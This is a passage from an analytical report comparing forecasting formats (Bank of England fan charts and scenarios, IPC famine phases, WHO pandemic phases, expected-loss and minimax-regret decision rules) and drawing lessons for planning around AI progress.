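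The Bank found that none of the alternatives it tested, including simple statistical models and a survey of outside forecasters, would have beaten its own forecasts over the past decade. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also reports that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate relative to common benchmarks. But these comparisons test only the Bank's central forecast, not the probability bands around it. Nobody could have known in 2021 that Russia would invade Ukraine, and this reasonably excuses errors in the central forecast. It is a poor excuse for the bands, because they exist to allow for shocks that nobody can foresee.

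### Bernanke's case against the charts

In July 2023 the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) wrote that the fan charts "should be eliminated" because they had weak conceptual foundations, told readers little that the Bank couldn't say more directly, and received little attention from the public. He also found that the MPC's adjustments to the width and tilt of the fan had little explicit basis in data. He did not base his recommendation on unusually poor forecasting by the Bank, since he found that accuracy had worsened to a similar degree at other central banks.

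The Bank's forecasts assume that interest rates will follow the path implied by financial markets, even when MPC members expect to set different rates. The probabilities in a fan chart are therefore conditional on an interest-rate path that the MPC may not intend to follow. Bernanke wanted the Bank to give the central forecast less prominence for this reason.

Bernanke recommended that the Bank publish scenarios beside its central forecast. A scenario can show what the MPC would do if energy prices jumped, or how badly a policy would turn out if one of the MPC's beliefs about the economy were wrong. A fan chart shows only that inflation might be higher or lower, without separating the causes. The Bank accepted all twelve of his recommendations, according to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*.

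### The case for repairing them

Several economists in Aikman and Barwell's collection thought Bernanke had found real faults but chosen the wrong remedy. Richard Barwell, an economist at BNP Paribas Asset Management, argues that interest rates should depend on the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by probability, rather than on the most likely one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that inflation will be 2% and a 20% chance that it will be 5%. The most likely outcome is on target, but the average is 2.6%, which is a reason to raise rates. Scenarios can show that 5% is possible, but without probabilities they can't give the average. Barwell concedes that the width and tilt of a fan chart are extremely hard to estimate, but he would have preferred the Bank to spend more effort on them because the attempt forces the MPC to think about what matters.

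Charles Goodhart, another former MPC member, responds to the criticism that the fan chart was ad hoc by arguing that choosing which scenarios to publish is surely more so, because the number of possible scenarios is huge. Aikman worries about accountability, because outsiders could compare the chart's bands with outcomes but he sees no clear way to do the same for scenarios. Bank staff are now working, however, on a statistical method for testing whether a set of scenarios covers the range of risks.

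Barker was more sympathetic to Bernanke. She thought the charts had probably outlived their usefulness, and that a very wide fan could make less informed readers think the Bank didn't know what it was doing. Scenarios would at least separate one kind of uncertainty from another. But she wanted to keep the central path, perhaps with a redesigned fan to show how known shocks might feed through.

A distinguished economist, whom the editors don't name, doubted that the way the Bank presented its forecasts had much to do with the inflation of 2022. In the economist's view, the Bank had misjudged the economy and would have set the same interest rates whether it published fan charts or scenarios.

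### Three scenarios and no forecast

The Bank made the change in steps. By 2025 it had stopped calling its central projection the MPC's "best collective judgement" and described it only as a reasonable baseline that a majority of members accepted. In November 2025 it published a scenario in which inflation was more persistent. The February 2026 report still had a central projection, with inflation back at about 2% from April.

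War in the Middle East then raised the price of oil from an average of $64 a barrel before the February report to $100 before the next one. In its April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), the Bank set out three scenarios and did not label any of them central. They differ in energy prices and in "second-round effects", meaning the further inflation that results when higher energy bills lead workers to seek higher wages and firms to raise prices.

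| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak oil price per barrel | $108 | $108 | $130 |
| Oil price at the end of the period | $72 | $81 | $92 |
| Second-round effects | None | Modest | Strong |
| Peak inflation | 3.6% | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| Inflation in mid-2029 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

All three scenarios assume the same path for interest rates. The Bank then used simple rules to work out how rates might have to differ in each case. In one set of calculations for Scenario C, the rate rose from 3.75% to about 5.25% by early 2027.

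In his speech *Central reservations* that June, the MPC member Alan Taylor (2026) said a key reason for leaving out a central forecast was that nobody could tell how the conflict would develop. The Bank had done this only once before in recent memory, in May 2020, when it replaced its forecast with a single illustrative scenario for the pandemic. That scenario was still the MPC's best guess, unlike any of the three in April.

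Taylor spent most of the speech defending the central forecast. He argued that every scenario departs from some baseline, so its writers need one whether or not they publish it. If a central bank won't say which outcome it thinks most likely, he said, markets and commentators will fill in their own answer. He added that removing the chart doesn't remove the uncertainty: "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there." He suggested that the Bank could publish guidance on probabilities with its scenarios.

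Taylor also showed what the three scenarios left out. Three paths for energy prices and three strengths of second-round effects make nine combinations, and the Bank had published only the three in which both rise together. Comparing A with C therefore doesn't show how much of the extra inflation comes from energy prices and how much from second-round effects. When he plotted all nine, the strength of second-round effects made little difference in the first year and much more in the second and third. Scenarios with the same path for energy prices would therefore be hard to tell apart until it was late to act, as with the OECD's growth paths for AI.

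Critics also asked whether the scenarios were consistent with the Bank's earlier work. Traders Union's *Bank of England oil shock forecasts face credibility questions*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report, says that they did not match the Bank's August 2025 estimates of how much a given rise in oil prices changes inflation and growth. In the April report, growth in the year to mid-2028 is 1.7% in all three scenarios, despite very different oil prices. The Bank argues that the effect of an energy shock depends on the state of the economy, which could explain part of the difference. But if the Bank changes its assumptions between reports without explanation, readers can't tell whether the outlook has changed or only the model.

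### The odds that readers had to find for themselves

The Bank attached no probabilities to the scenarios, but most members ranked them in words in their individual paragraphs of the minutes, published in its *Monetary Policy Summary, April 2026* (2026). The governor, Andrew Bailey, put most weight on B and "some weight" on C. Sarah Breeden also put most weight on B but did not judge C likely. Dave Ramsden gave A and B equal weight. Megan Greene thought inflation might end up between B and C, while Taylor leaned towards the milder end. Catherine Mann expected stronger second-round effects than the scenarios assumed.

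This is more informative than only calling the scenarios plausible, as the OECD did with its four AI scenarios, because readers can see who disagrees and in which direction. But readers can take the words to mean different probabilities, as Kent found with "serious possibility". If the rest of the weight is on B, the average peak in inflation is about 4.0% when "some weight" on C means 10%, and about 4.6% when it means 35%.

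The April report said only that Scenario C's energy prices were in the "upper tail" of what option prices implied. In June, Taylor said that staff had set them at roughly the 95th percentile, which means that traders were pricing in about a 5% chance of energy costing more. That figure covers only part of the scenario, but it would have helped readers in April decide how seriously to take Scenario C.

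Within a day of the announcement, traders had lowered the probability they gave to a June rate rise from 70% to about 60%, and the number of rises they expected by the end of the year from 3 to 2.6, according to Peel Hunt's *Bank of England scenarios from the April Monetary Policy Report* (2026). The Bank published its vote and minutes at the same time, so the scenarios may not have caused the change. The broker Pepperstone headed part of its *April 2026 BoE Review* (2026) "Scenarios Give Little Clarity".

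The scenarios worked better for explaining what the Bank would do. The Bank asked market participants where interest rates would be under scenarios A, B and C, and Taylor found their answers broadly in line with the policies he had in mind for each. Because these forecasts are conditional, people can agree on them even if they disagree about the war.

### The central projection returns

The Bank went without a central projection for only one quarterly report. In the July *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) it published a baseline again, between a milder scenario and an adverse one. It described the risks to inflation as "tilted to the upside" but did not quantify the tilt. Barwell had predicted in 2024 that the Bank would say whether the average was above the most likely outcome, but not by how much.

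In July, Bank staff expected inflation of 3.2% at the end of the year. Energy prices then rose further, and in the November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) the Bank expected inflation to reach about 5% by the middle of 2027. The MPC raised its interest rate to 4%. The July wording was right about the direction of the risk but did not give its size, so a reader could not have known whether the Bank considered 5% inflation a one-in-four or a one-in-fifty possibility.

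The new peak lies between those of Scenarios B and C, where Greene had thought inflation might end up. This counts somewhat in favour of the April scenarios, though a range as wide as 3.6% to 6.2% was likely to include the new peak. The Bank published no fan chart in April, so it is impossible to tell whether one would have done better.

Commentators went back to a single number as soon as they had one. The Resolution Foundation's *Bank pushes up inflation peak to 4.9 per cent* put the figure in its headline. Three weeks later, the governor told MPs that the peak would be lower if oil and gas prices stayed where they were (Ingham, 2026, *Inflation peak could be lower if energy prices hold, says Bailey*).

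### How much of this applies to AI

Bernanke's complaint about weak foundations applies more strongly to AI. The Bank could base its bands on decades of errors in forecasting the same quantity. AI forecasters have only a few years of results, and most of those are misses in the same direction. The width of any bands around the date of AGI would therefore be almost entirely judgement. Barwell's reply still holds, since a panel that has to draw the bands must discuss how wrong it could be. People who forecast AI company revenue a year or two ahead are closer to the Bank's position, because they can compare their forecasts with results every year.

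His complaint that the public ignored the charts matters less for AI planning. The Bank has to explain itself to millions of people, and it influences the economy partly by changing what they expect. A ministry planning for AI may have only a few dozen readers, and it can teach them in an afternoon to use a fan chart.

The greatest difference is how often each has to decide. The MPC votes on interest rates eight times a year and can reverse a mistake within weeks. In April several members said that holding the rate would give them time to learn more about the shock, and Taylor expected to know more by June or July. For a choice that lasts six weeks, it may be enough to know that a policy is tolerable in scenarios A and B and can be changed quickly if C occurs. An AI company that reviews its monitoring of a new model every month is in a similar position. But a government deciding whether to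 build a power station for data centres can't undo the construction if AI progress slows, so it has to weigh the futures against one another before it commits the money.

Unlike AI planners, the Bank could also take the odds of extreme energy prices from a large options market, and it had a tested baseline to restore in July. For large, irreversible decisions, the July format, a baseline with a milder and a worse case, is a better model for AI planners than the April format, but they would need to add the probabilities that the Bank left out of both.

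## How phase classifications have worked in famines and pandemics

The Bank of England and the climate modellers left readers to decide what to do about each scenario. The designers of a phase classification can decide part of this in advance by attaching an action to each phase. Aid agencies have used such a scale for hunger since 2004, and governments used another during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Both scales have records long enough to check whether officials act sooner or better when they have one.

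### Five phases of hunger

Donors use the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) to allocate more than $6 billion in humanitarian aid a year. USAID's *IPC Explainer Graphic* (2022), a guide from what was then the US foreign aid agency, gives the conditions to expect in each of its phases:

| Phase | Children with acute malnutrition | Deaths per 10,000 people a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimal | Under 5% | Under 1 |
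| 2. Stressed | 5–10% | Under 1 |
| 3. Crisis | 10–15% | Under 1 |
| 4. Emergency | 15–30% | 1–2 |
| 5. Famine | 30% or more | 2 or more |

An area's phase is the worst one that at least 20% of its households have reached. Suppose 12% of the households in a district are in Phase 4 (emergency) and another 10% are in Phase 3. The district is classified as Phase 3, because 22% of its households are in Phase 3 or worse but only 12% are in Phase 4.

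An area is normally classified as being in famine only if it reaches three thresholds: at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day. Better World Campaign's *IPC Famine Factsheet* (2025) explains that a household can be in Phase 5, which is then called "Catastrophe", even if its area is not in famine. This can happen when too few other households there are in Phase 5, or when malnutrition and deaths have not yet reached the thresholds.

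Analysts in each country meet to compare data on food prices, weather and diets, discuss local conditions and agree on a phase for each district. If they find signs of famine, the IPC brings in a Famine Review Committee to examine the evidence. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government funds, makes separate assessments using the main IPC protocols. Busker (2024) describes FEWS NET as the most widely used early-warning system for Africa.

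Both systems publish a current phase and a projected phase for the coming months. The projected phase is a forecast without a probability, but unlike the OECD's AI scenarios, it commits the analysts to one outcome, which anyone can compare with the next assessment.

### How often the projections were right

Backer and Billing (2021), in *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa*, checked FEWS NET's projections for 25 countries from 2009 to 2020 and found them 84% accurate. *Food insecurity projections for anticipatory action*, from the Heidelberg research institute HeiGIT, reports lower figures for Somalia, where later assessments matched 61.8% of FEWS NET's projections and 64.5% of the IPC's between 2017 and 2025.

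A high hit rate can be easy to achieve where little changes. If 90 out of 100 districts stay in the same phase, someone who always predicts no change will be right 90% of the time and miss every new crisis. Somalia has had several severe droughts, so its lower figures don't necessarily mean its analysts were worse.

When the Somali projections were wrong, they tended to be too low for the mild phases and too high for the severe ones. HeiGIT attributes this to caution, since analysts would rather raise a false alarm than miss a disaster. But some of the pattern would appear even without caution, because a wrong projection of Phase 1, the lowest phase, is always too low and a wrong projection of Phase 5, the highest, is always too high.

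Anticipation Hub's *Food insecurity data for anticipatory action* reports that projections of Phase 4 were more often followed by an assessment of a milder phase than by one of Phase 4. Most errors were of only one phase, but errors were more frequent during major droughts, when aid agencies most need the projections.

These errors matter because some agencies release money before a disaster if the projected phase is severe enough. An agency that used Phase 4 as its trigger in Somalia would have paid out considerably more often with FEWS NET's projections than with the IPC's, although the two were almost equally accurate. To weigh the cost of early aid against the expected loss, the agency would need to know how often a projection of Phase 4 comes true. The phase label doesn't include this probability, but the agency can estimate it from past projections.

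The hit rates compare forecasts with later assessments by analysts who use the same protocols, so they check one judgement against another. A successful warning can also count as an error, because the predicted hunger doesn't happen if aid arrives in time. Hope Michelson, an economist who has studied the IPC, says in UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity* that if the assessments are correct and effective, "they're always wrong".

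### The line at 20%

The IPC considers an area in urgent need of aid once it reaches Phase 3. A district of a million people is in Phase 2 if 190,000 of them are hungry and in Phase 3 if 200,000 are. The difference is 1% of the population, well within the error of a survey in a war zone, so analysts with conflicting data could defend either classification.

In 2021 the IPC asked outside researchers to evaluate its work. Michelson, Kathy Baylis and colleagues first interviewed about 20 organisations that use the classifications, and found that users tend to assume the IPC exaggerates. They then examined nearly 10,000 assessments from 2017 to 2023, covering 917 million people in 33 countries. UC Santa Barbara's report on the study, published in *Nature Food* in 2025, describes "bunching", with a suspiciously large number of areas falling just below 20%. From the same data, the researchers estimated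 that 293.1 million people were in Phase 3 or worse. The IPC had counted 226.9 million, so by this estimate it missed more than one in five.

Baylis thinks the analysts fear being accused of overcounting, so they choose the lower figure when in doubt. The bunching doesn't prove this, since pressure from governments could also cause it, but undercounting was worse where the data were noisier, which fits the explanation. The 293.1 million is also an estimate from imperfect data. Even so, the study is a warning for anyone who designs a threshold. The 20% line seems to have distorted the hunger estimates as well as the labels that depend on them, so a donor who read only the population figures would still have been misled.

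The undercounting also makes the record in Somalia harder to judge. Some projections that looked too high may have been right if the current assessments they were compared with were too low.

A phase scale gives no warning where nobody collects the data. According to the World Bank, 18 of the 65 countries and territories chosen for a 2026 report on food crises had no usable figures on acute hunger. The reasons included a lack of money and restrictions on collecting or sharing data. FEWS NET went offline for a time after disruptions to US aid funding.

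### Why a famine declaration comes late

In an area of a million people, the mortality threshold for famine is 200 deaths a day. If 190 people a day are dying, the area is still in Phase 4, and after three months at that rate about 17,000 people will have died without a famine classification. Analysts also need time to collect evidence of deaths, and the review committee needs time to check it. Concern Worldwide's *What is famine?* says that governments decide whether to declare a famine, and that many of the countries most at risk lack infrastructure.

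The delay comes from using the death rate as an indicator. High food prices and failed rains precede hunger, and malnutrition usually precedes mass deaths, but the death rate reaches its threshold only when many people are already dying. This makes a famine classification hard to dismiss as exaggeration, but donors who wait for one will send aid only after many people have died.

The IPC has two ways around the problem. It can classify an area as "Famine Likely" when the available evidence points to famine but is incomplete, and it can project a famine before one begins. More importantly, the IPC treats areas in Phase 3 or above as needing urgent help, so a donor can act at Phase 3 without knowing whether the area will ever meet the definition of famine.

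### Six phases of influenza

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, has used phases in its pandemic plans since 1999. It posted a revised six-phase scale on its website on April 25, 2009, just as a new strain of H1N1 influenza, "swine flu", was spreading in Mexico and the United States. The official review of the response, WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), reproduces the scale, which comes down to this:

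| Phase | Spread of the new virus | Estimated probability of a pandemic | Main action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Among animals, with at most small clusters of human cases | Uncertain | Write and rehearse plans |
| 4 | Sustained outbreaks in a human community | Medium to high | Contain the virus where it started |
| 5 | Sustained outbreaks in two countries of one WHO region | High to certain | Affected countries carry out their plans |
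| 6 | The same in a country of another region | Pandemic in progress | Affected countries carry out their plans |

WHO attached probabilities to its phases, but in words as vague as those that troubled Sherman Kent. It defined the phases by how far a virus has spread, not by how ill it makes people.

WHO moved from Phase 3 to Phase 4 on April 27 and to Phase 5 two days later. Phase 4 called mainly for containing the virus at its source, but WHO declared it while announcing that the virus had already spread too widely to contain. The UK confirmed its first cases on April 27 and activated its own plan without waiting for Phase 5. WHO did not declare Phase 6 until June 11, when dozens of countries had cases. Some countries affected early thought the declarations came too late, while some affected later thought they came too soon.

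The phases did help with actions that made sense however the pandemic developed. Immediately after declaring Phase 5, WHO began sending stockpiled antiviral drugs to Mexico and 71 low-income countries, and delivered them within a month. The planning also left countries better prepared than they would have been a few years earlier. About three-quarters of them had a pandemic plan when the virus appeared, though only 8% had tested theirs in an exercise.

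### A top phase for a moderate disease

Most of those plans came from years of preparation for H5N1 bird flu, which kills about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely spreads from person to person. H1N1 spread easily, but the vast majority of patients didn't need hospital care. WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, said on the day she declared Phase 6 that the pandemic appeared to be of moderate severity. Two days earlier, her colleague Keiji Fukuda had told journalists that a higher phase would not mean people were getting sicker.

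But declaring Phase 6, the top phase, had financial consequences, because some governments had signed contracts with vaccine manufacturers that took effect when WHO declared it. By the time vaccine was plentiful, public interest had faded in some countries, and tests had shown that most people needed one dose instead of the expected two. Some governments were left with unused vaccine, while many people in other parts of the world had little or no access to it.

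Critics accused WHO of rushing to Phase 6 to enrich the manufacturers. WHO's review committee, a group of outside experts, found no evidence of this and concluded that WHO had waited until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. But WHO had made the suspicion worse by describing pandemics on one of its web pages as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", although the official definition mentioned only spread, and by altering such pages without explanation.

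A severity scale might well have justified the same vaccine orders, because governments had to place them in mid-2009, when the severity was still very uncertain. Of 899 patients admitted to hospital in Mexico that spring, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those 58 died. In August, advisers to the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The midpoint was five times the number that researchers later estimated. Contracts that let governments reduce their orders as evidence came in would probably have saved more money than a severity scale.

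Severity is also harder to observe than spread. Mexico at first hospitalized every patient to slow the virus, so its admission figures made the disease look worse than it was. Countries with few hospital beds reported low admission rates because they could not admit many patients. Before the pandemic, the US had a five-point severity index based largely on the share of patients who die, but WHO had decided that conditions varied too much for a fixed index to work worldwide.

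The committee called the phase structure "needlessly complex" because it had more stages than distinct responses. For example, WHO recommended the same actions to an affected country in phases 5 and 6. The committee suggested three phases, and recommended that WHO measure the severity of every influenza epidemic so that officials would have practice before the next pandemic. It also wanted WHO to define "mild", "moderate" and "severe" in numbers.

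### What replaced the six phases

In 2013 WHO replaced the scale with four global phases: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. They take account of the disease as well as its spread. WHO (2013) describes the phases as an average of the situation in all countries, so one country may be fighting an outbreak while another is still preparing for one. A later edition, WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Risk Management Guidance* (2017), separates the global phases from national decisions and urges each country to act on its own risk assessment.

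WHO's old pandemic phases described the whole world, but governments used them to decide what to do at home, sometimes before they had a single case. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which is used for famines, never had this problem because each phase describes a single district and aid goes to that district.

The new phases are less likely to set off action, whether right or wrong. A health minister who learns that the world is in the alert phase still has to work out what her own country should do, which takes time and expertise that poorer countries may not have. Contracts can also still depend on WHO declaring a pandemic, which it may do separately from the phases. Since September 2025, international health rules have included a "pandemic emergency" as the highest level of alert, and its definition covers disruption as well as spread.

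### Thresholds for AI

AI companies' capability thresholds suit the actions they trigger fairly well, because a company tests a model and applies the safeguards to that same model, much as aid agencies classify and help the same district. The fit would be worse if a government tied all its AI policies to METR's time horizon, which, like the influenza phases, doesn't measure harm. A government that funded help for displaced workers as soon as the horizon passed one month might start paying years before or after those workers lost their jobs.

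AI thresholds are harder to observe than famine thresholds. Outsiders can check whether 30% of children are malnourished, but deciding whether a model gives "serious help" to someone building a weapon takes judgement. The companies making that judgement also have money at stake, which is a stronger pressure than the criticism IPC analysts seem to fear. Researchers found the IPC's bunching by studying thousands of assessments. The leading AI companies release too few models for anyone to find such a pattern, so outside evaluators would need to see detailed test results for each one.

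Companies have an advantage in speed, because they can measure a dangerous capability before anyone uses it to do harm. Anthropic's precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4 resemble a "Famine Likely" classification, since both allow action on incomplete evidence. But WHO failed to contain the virus because it had spread before the phase changed, and a company could have the same problem if a model crossed a threshold while its safeguards were still months from being ready. To prepare them in time, the company needs to know roughly when a model will cross the threshold, and a phase scale can't provide that without a forecast.

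## Which approach leads to better decisions

Suppose a government must decide this year how much to spend on protecting hospitals and power stations from AI-assisted cyberattacks. It can wait. It can hedge, by protecting the most important sites and training people who could protect the others later. Or it can commit to replacing vulnerable computer systems everywhere. These invented losses, in billions, include both the spending and the damage from attacks:

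| Option | Slow AI progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Hedge | 10 | 15 | 40 |
| Commit | 30 | 25 | 20 |

Committing costs least under rapid progress because the new systems would also let hospitals use better AI sooner.

### One choice made three ways

A planner who gives slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20% can calculate the expected loss from hedging:

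0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 + 0.2 × 40 = 18.5

Waiting has an expected loss of 30 and committing 25.5, so the government should hedge.

A planner who won't give probabilities can compare regrets, as in the earlier example about retraining workers. An option's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best option for that future. Under the rule economists call "minimax regret", the planner picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

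| Option | Regret if slow | Regret if moderate | Regret if rapid | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 5 | 80 | 80 |
| Hedge | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Commit | 30 | 10 | 0 | 30 |

This rule also chooses hedging.

A planner who prefers a phase classification can start by hedging and agree on a trigger for moving to the full programme, but still needs probabilities to judge whether the trigger is a good one. Suppose a timely move under rapid progress cuts the loss from 40 to 28, while a false alarm under moderate progress raises it from 15 to 27. Both changes are 12, and moderate progress is two and a half times as likely as rapid progress, so the trigger is worth having only if it goes off more than two and a half times as often under rapid progress as under moderate progress. If it catches 80% of the rapid cases, misfires in 10% of the moderate ones and never goes off under slow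 progress, the expected loss falls from 18.5 to about 17.2. If it misfires in 40% of the moderate cases instead, the government would do better without it.

### How precise the probabilities must be

The probability of rapid progress can vary a great deal before the choice changes. Call it r, and keep slow and moderate progress in the ratio 3 to 5. The expected losses are then

- Wait: 12.5 + 87.5r
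- Hedge: 13.1 + 26.9r
- Commit: 26.9 − 6.9r

Hedging has the lowest expected loss when r, the chance of rapid progress, is between about 1% and 41%. Two forecasters who put that chance at 5% and 35% should therefore both hedge. Just outside this range, choosing the wrong option adds little to the expected loss. At 45%, for example, the expected loss is 25.2 for hedging and 23.8 for committing.

The range of r for which hedging is best is narrower if the planner is also unsure of the ratio of slow to moderate progress. Someone who doubts that AI will progress rapidly may also think slow progress is much more likely than moderate progress. If all the remaining probability goes to slow progress, hedging beats waiting only when r is above 14%. If it all goes to moderate progress, committing is best once r passes 33%. Hedging is therefore best between 14% and 33%, however the planner divides the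 remaining probability.

The losses can matter as much as the probabilities. Sarma and colleagues point out that two people who accept the same forecast, such as a government official and a venture capitalist, may still make different choices because they weigh security against innovation differently. If someone puts the loss from waiting under rapid progress at 30 instead of 100, the expected loss from waiting falls from 30 to 16, and waiting becomes the best choice. That person and the official might argue about how fast AI will improve when they really disagree about how much damage rapid progress would do.

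Probabilities also let a government calculate the most it should spend on research, which minimax regret does not. If it could learn the speed of progress before choosing, it would wait, hedge or commit as appropriate, with an expected loss of 11.5 billion. That is 7 billion less than if it hedged without the information, so it shouldn't spend more than 7 billion to find out.

### How the list can change the answer

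Adding an option that nobody wants can change which option minimax regret selects. Suppose an adviser proposes an emergency programme that loses 80 under slow progress, 60 under moderate progress and nothing under rapid progress. At the probabilities above, its expected loss is 54, far worse than any other option. But it sets a new best result for rapid progress, so the regret from hedging in that case rises from 20 to 40. The largest regret from committing is still 30, so the rule now selects committing instead of hedging. The government would spend more because of a proposal it had rejected, even though the expected losses of the original three options stay the same.

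An extreme extra future can have the same effect, as in the retraining example. If the planner leaves out the emergency programme and adds a future of runaway progress, in which waiting loses 300, hedging 150 and committing 60, then hedging has a regret of 90 and the rule switches to committing. With probabilities, the planner can calculate that the switch is justified only if runaway progress is more than about 7% likely. A planner who relies on regrets can at least check whether a few additions like this change the choice.

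### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

Robust decision making, developed by researchers at RAND, is a method for people who can't agree on probabilities at the start but may be able to answer a narrower question about them later. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues set out the central idea in a 2004 paper on climate policy.

Analysts begin with a plan, such as hedging, and decide what would count as failure, such as a loss above 30 billion. They then build a computer model and test the plan under thousands of combinations of assumptions, without assigning a probability to any combination. For cyber defence, the assumptions might include how fast AI gets better at hacking, how soon criminals obtain the best systems, and how long hospitals take to replace old equipment.

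The analysts then search the results for a few conditions that most of the failures share. They might find that hedging fails mainly when AI's hacking ability doubles in under five months and hospitals need more than three years to replace their equipment. These conditions describe a scenario, which the analysts found by testing the plan and which workshop participants might never have thought of.

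The analysts consider likelihood only at this point. Suppose hedging loses 40 and committing loses 20 when both conditions hold, while in all other futures hedging loses an average of 13.1 and committing 26.9. Committing is then better only if the chance of both conditions occurring together is above 41%. Officials who could never agree on a full set of probabilities may well agree that this chance is below 41%. They can also look for changes to the hedging plan that would stop it from failing when both conditions hold.

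Lempert and his RAND colleague David Groves reported in 2010 on how the method worked for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in southern California. They found that its existing plan could become very expensive if rainfall declined sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the region's aquifer. They then tested a plan that expanded groundwater storage and water recycling sooner and added other measures if monitoring pointed to a shortage. That plan became very expensive in fewer of the simulated futures.

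The analysts counted futures without giving them probabilities, so their result doesn't show how much less likely an expensive outcome became. The result also depends on the model. Unlike water engineers, AI planners can't test their model against decades of records. If it leaves out an important way for the plan to fail, running it more times won't reveal the omission.

Computers can also help write the futures. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that works out every combination of outcomes that a set of rules allows within a limited number of events. The program started with relations among six countries on January 1, 2021, and allowed up to five events. Across its scenarios, 5 of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war, including all three pairs that actually did by January 2026. Five pairs picked at random would have had about a 2% chance of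 including all three. But the program's designers published it after those wars had begun, so they may have chosen countries and rules that suited the result. People planning for AI would have to write the rules without knowing what happens next.

### Why a detailed story seems more likely

Planners who write scenarios by hand depend on people's reactions to stories, and detail can distort those reactions. Consider two statements about 2030:

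- A cyberattack shuts down a national power grid.
- A criminal group with a stolen AI model shuts down a national power grid after the operator delays an upgrade.

A prediction that an attack will happen in a particular way can't be more likely than a prediction that it will happen at all, because whenever the detailed prediction is true, the general one is too. If the general prediction has a 10% chance, and a fifth of such attacks would happen in the way described, the detailed one has a 2% chance. Many people nevertheless judge the detailed prediction more likely, a mistake the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy.

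Tversky and Kahneman found the same mistake among professional forecasters. In 1982 they asked one group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group only how likely a break in relations was, for any reason. The first group gave higher probabilities on average.

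A story gives a cause for an event, while a bare statement leaves readers to work out how the event could happen. Having a cause makes the event easier to picture, and people seem to treat events that are easy to picture as likely.

Philip Tetlock tested how scenario exercises affect experts during his long study of political forecasting. He asked some about Canada's future, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, and others about the Japanese economy. Both groups first gave probabilities for a few broad outcomes. Then they considered many specific paths to those outcomes, with different election results, economic conditions and levels of hostility, and gave a probability for each path.

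Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that the probabilities experts gave to Canada's possible futures added up to 100% before the scenario exercise and to an average of 158% after it. The total was 209% among the experts Tetlock calls "foxes", who combine many ideas and change their minds readily. The totals for "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big theory, changed less. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that the exercises affected specialists more than other forecasters, and raised the probabilities of scenarios of change more than those of scenarios in which things stayed the same. In a passage that Econlib (2006) quotes, Tetlock explains that vivid and plausible plots make it harder to keep the other possibilities in mind.

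Scaling the probabilities back to a total of 100% would restore the original ones only if they had all risen in the same proportion, but stories of change gain more probability than others. Suppose the cyber-defence planner attends a workshop and then raises rapid progress from 20% to 60%, but leaves slow progress at 30% and moderate progress at 50%. The total is now 140%. Scaling it back to 100% puts rapid progress at 43%, just above the 41% at which committing becomes the best option. If the planner's first probabilities were right, committing adds 7 billion to the expected loss.

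Tetlock saw something similar when he told the experts to make their probabilities add up to 100% again. Hedgehogs tended to return to their original answers. Foxes kept part of the change, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence than the probabilities that added up to impossible totals, because the exercises covered only two countries and made experts give more weight to changes that didn't happen. Quebec voted against independence in 1995 by about one percentage point, so a slightly different vote might have made the same exercise look helpful.

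Some experts have the opposite problem. Tetlock and Lebow (2017), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts with strong theories and a liking for settled explanations were more likely to reject suggestions that history had nearly turned out differently. Scenario planners want to help these experts, but Collins concludes that the exercises failed to open the hedgehogs' minds. LeCompte reports that the exercises did help both groups recall their earlier forecasts more accurately, when they reconsidered how things had looked at the time.

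A planner can guard against a workshop distorting their probability estimates by writing them down before and after it. If their estimate of the chance of rapid progress has doubled, they should be able to name the fact or argument that justified the change.

### What scenario exercises do to confidence and framing

By 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American companies reported using scenario planning. Yet more than thirty years later, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three experiments in the research literature on whether it influences managers' judgement, all with students as subjects.

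Two of those experiments concerned overconfidence, which scenario planning should reduce by making people consider more possibilities. In *Multiple scenario development*, Schoemaker (1993) asked MBA students to forecast quantities such as a company's market share and to give a range around each forecast. According to Phadnis and colleagues, the students widened their ranges after using scenarios. But the study had no control group, so making the same forecasts a second time might have had that effect even without scenarios.

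Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite in 1996. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast quantities such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago about fifty years ahead. Students who read one or more scenarios became more confident than a control group. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the MBA students knew more about their topics.

Extreme stories can also backfire. According to a note in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning*, people who had to think of reasons for extreme outcomes sometimes narrowed their ranges because they didn't believe their own reasons. An AI scenario that readers find absurd could therefore make them more confident that nothing unusual will happen.

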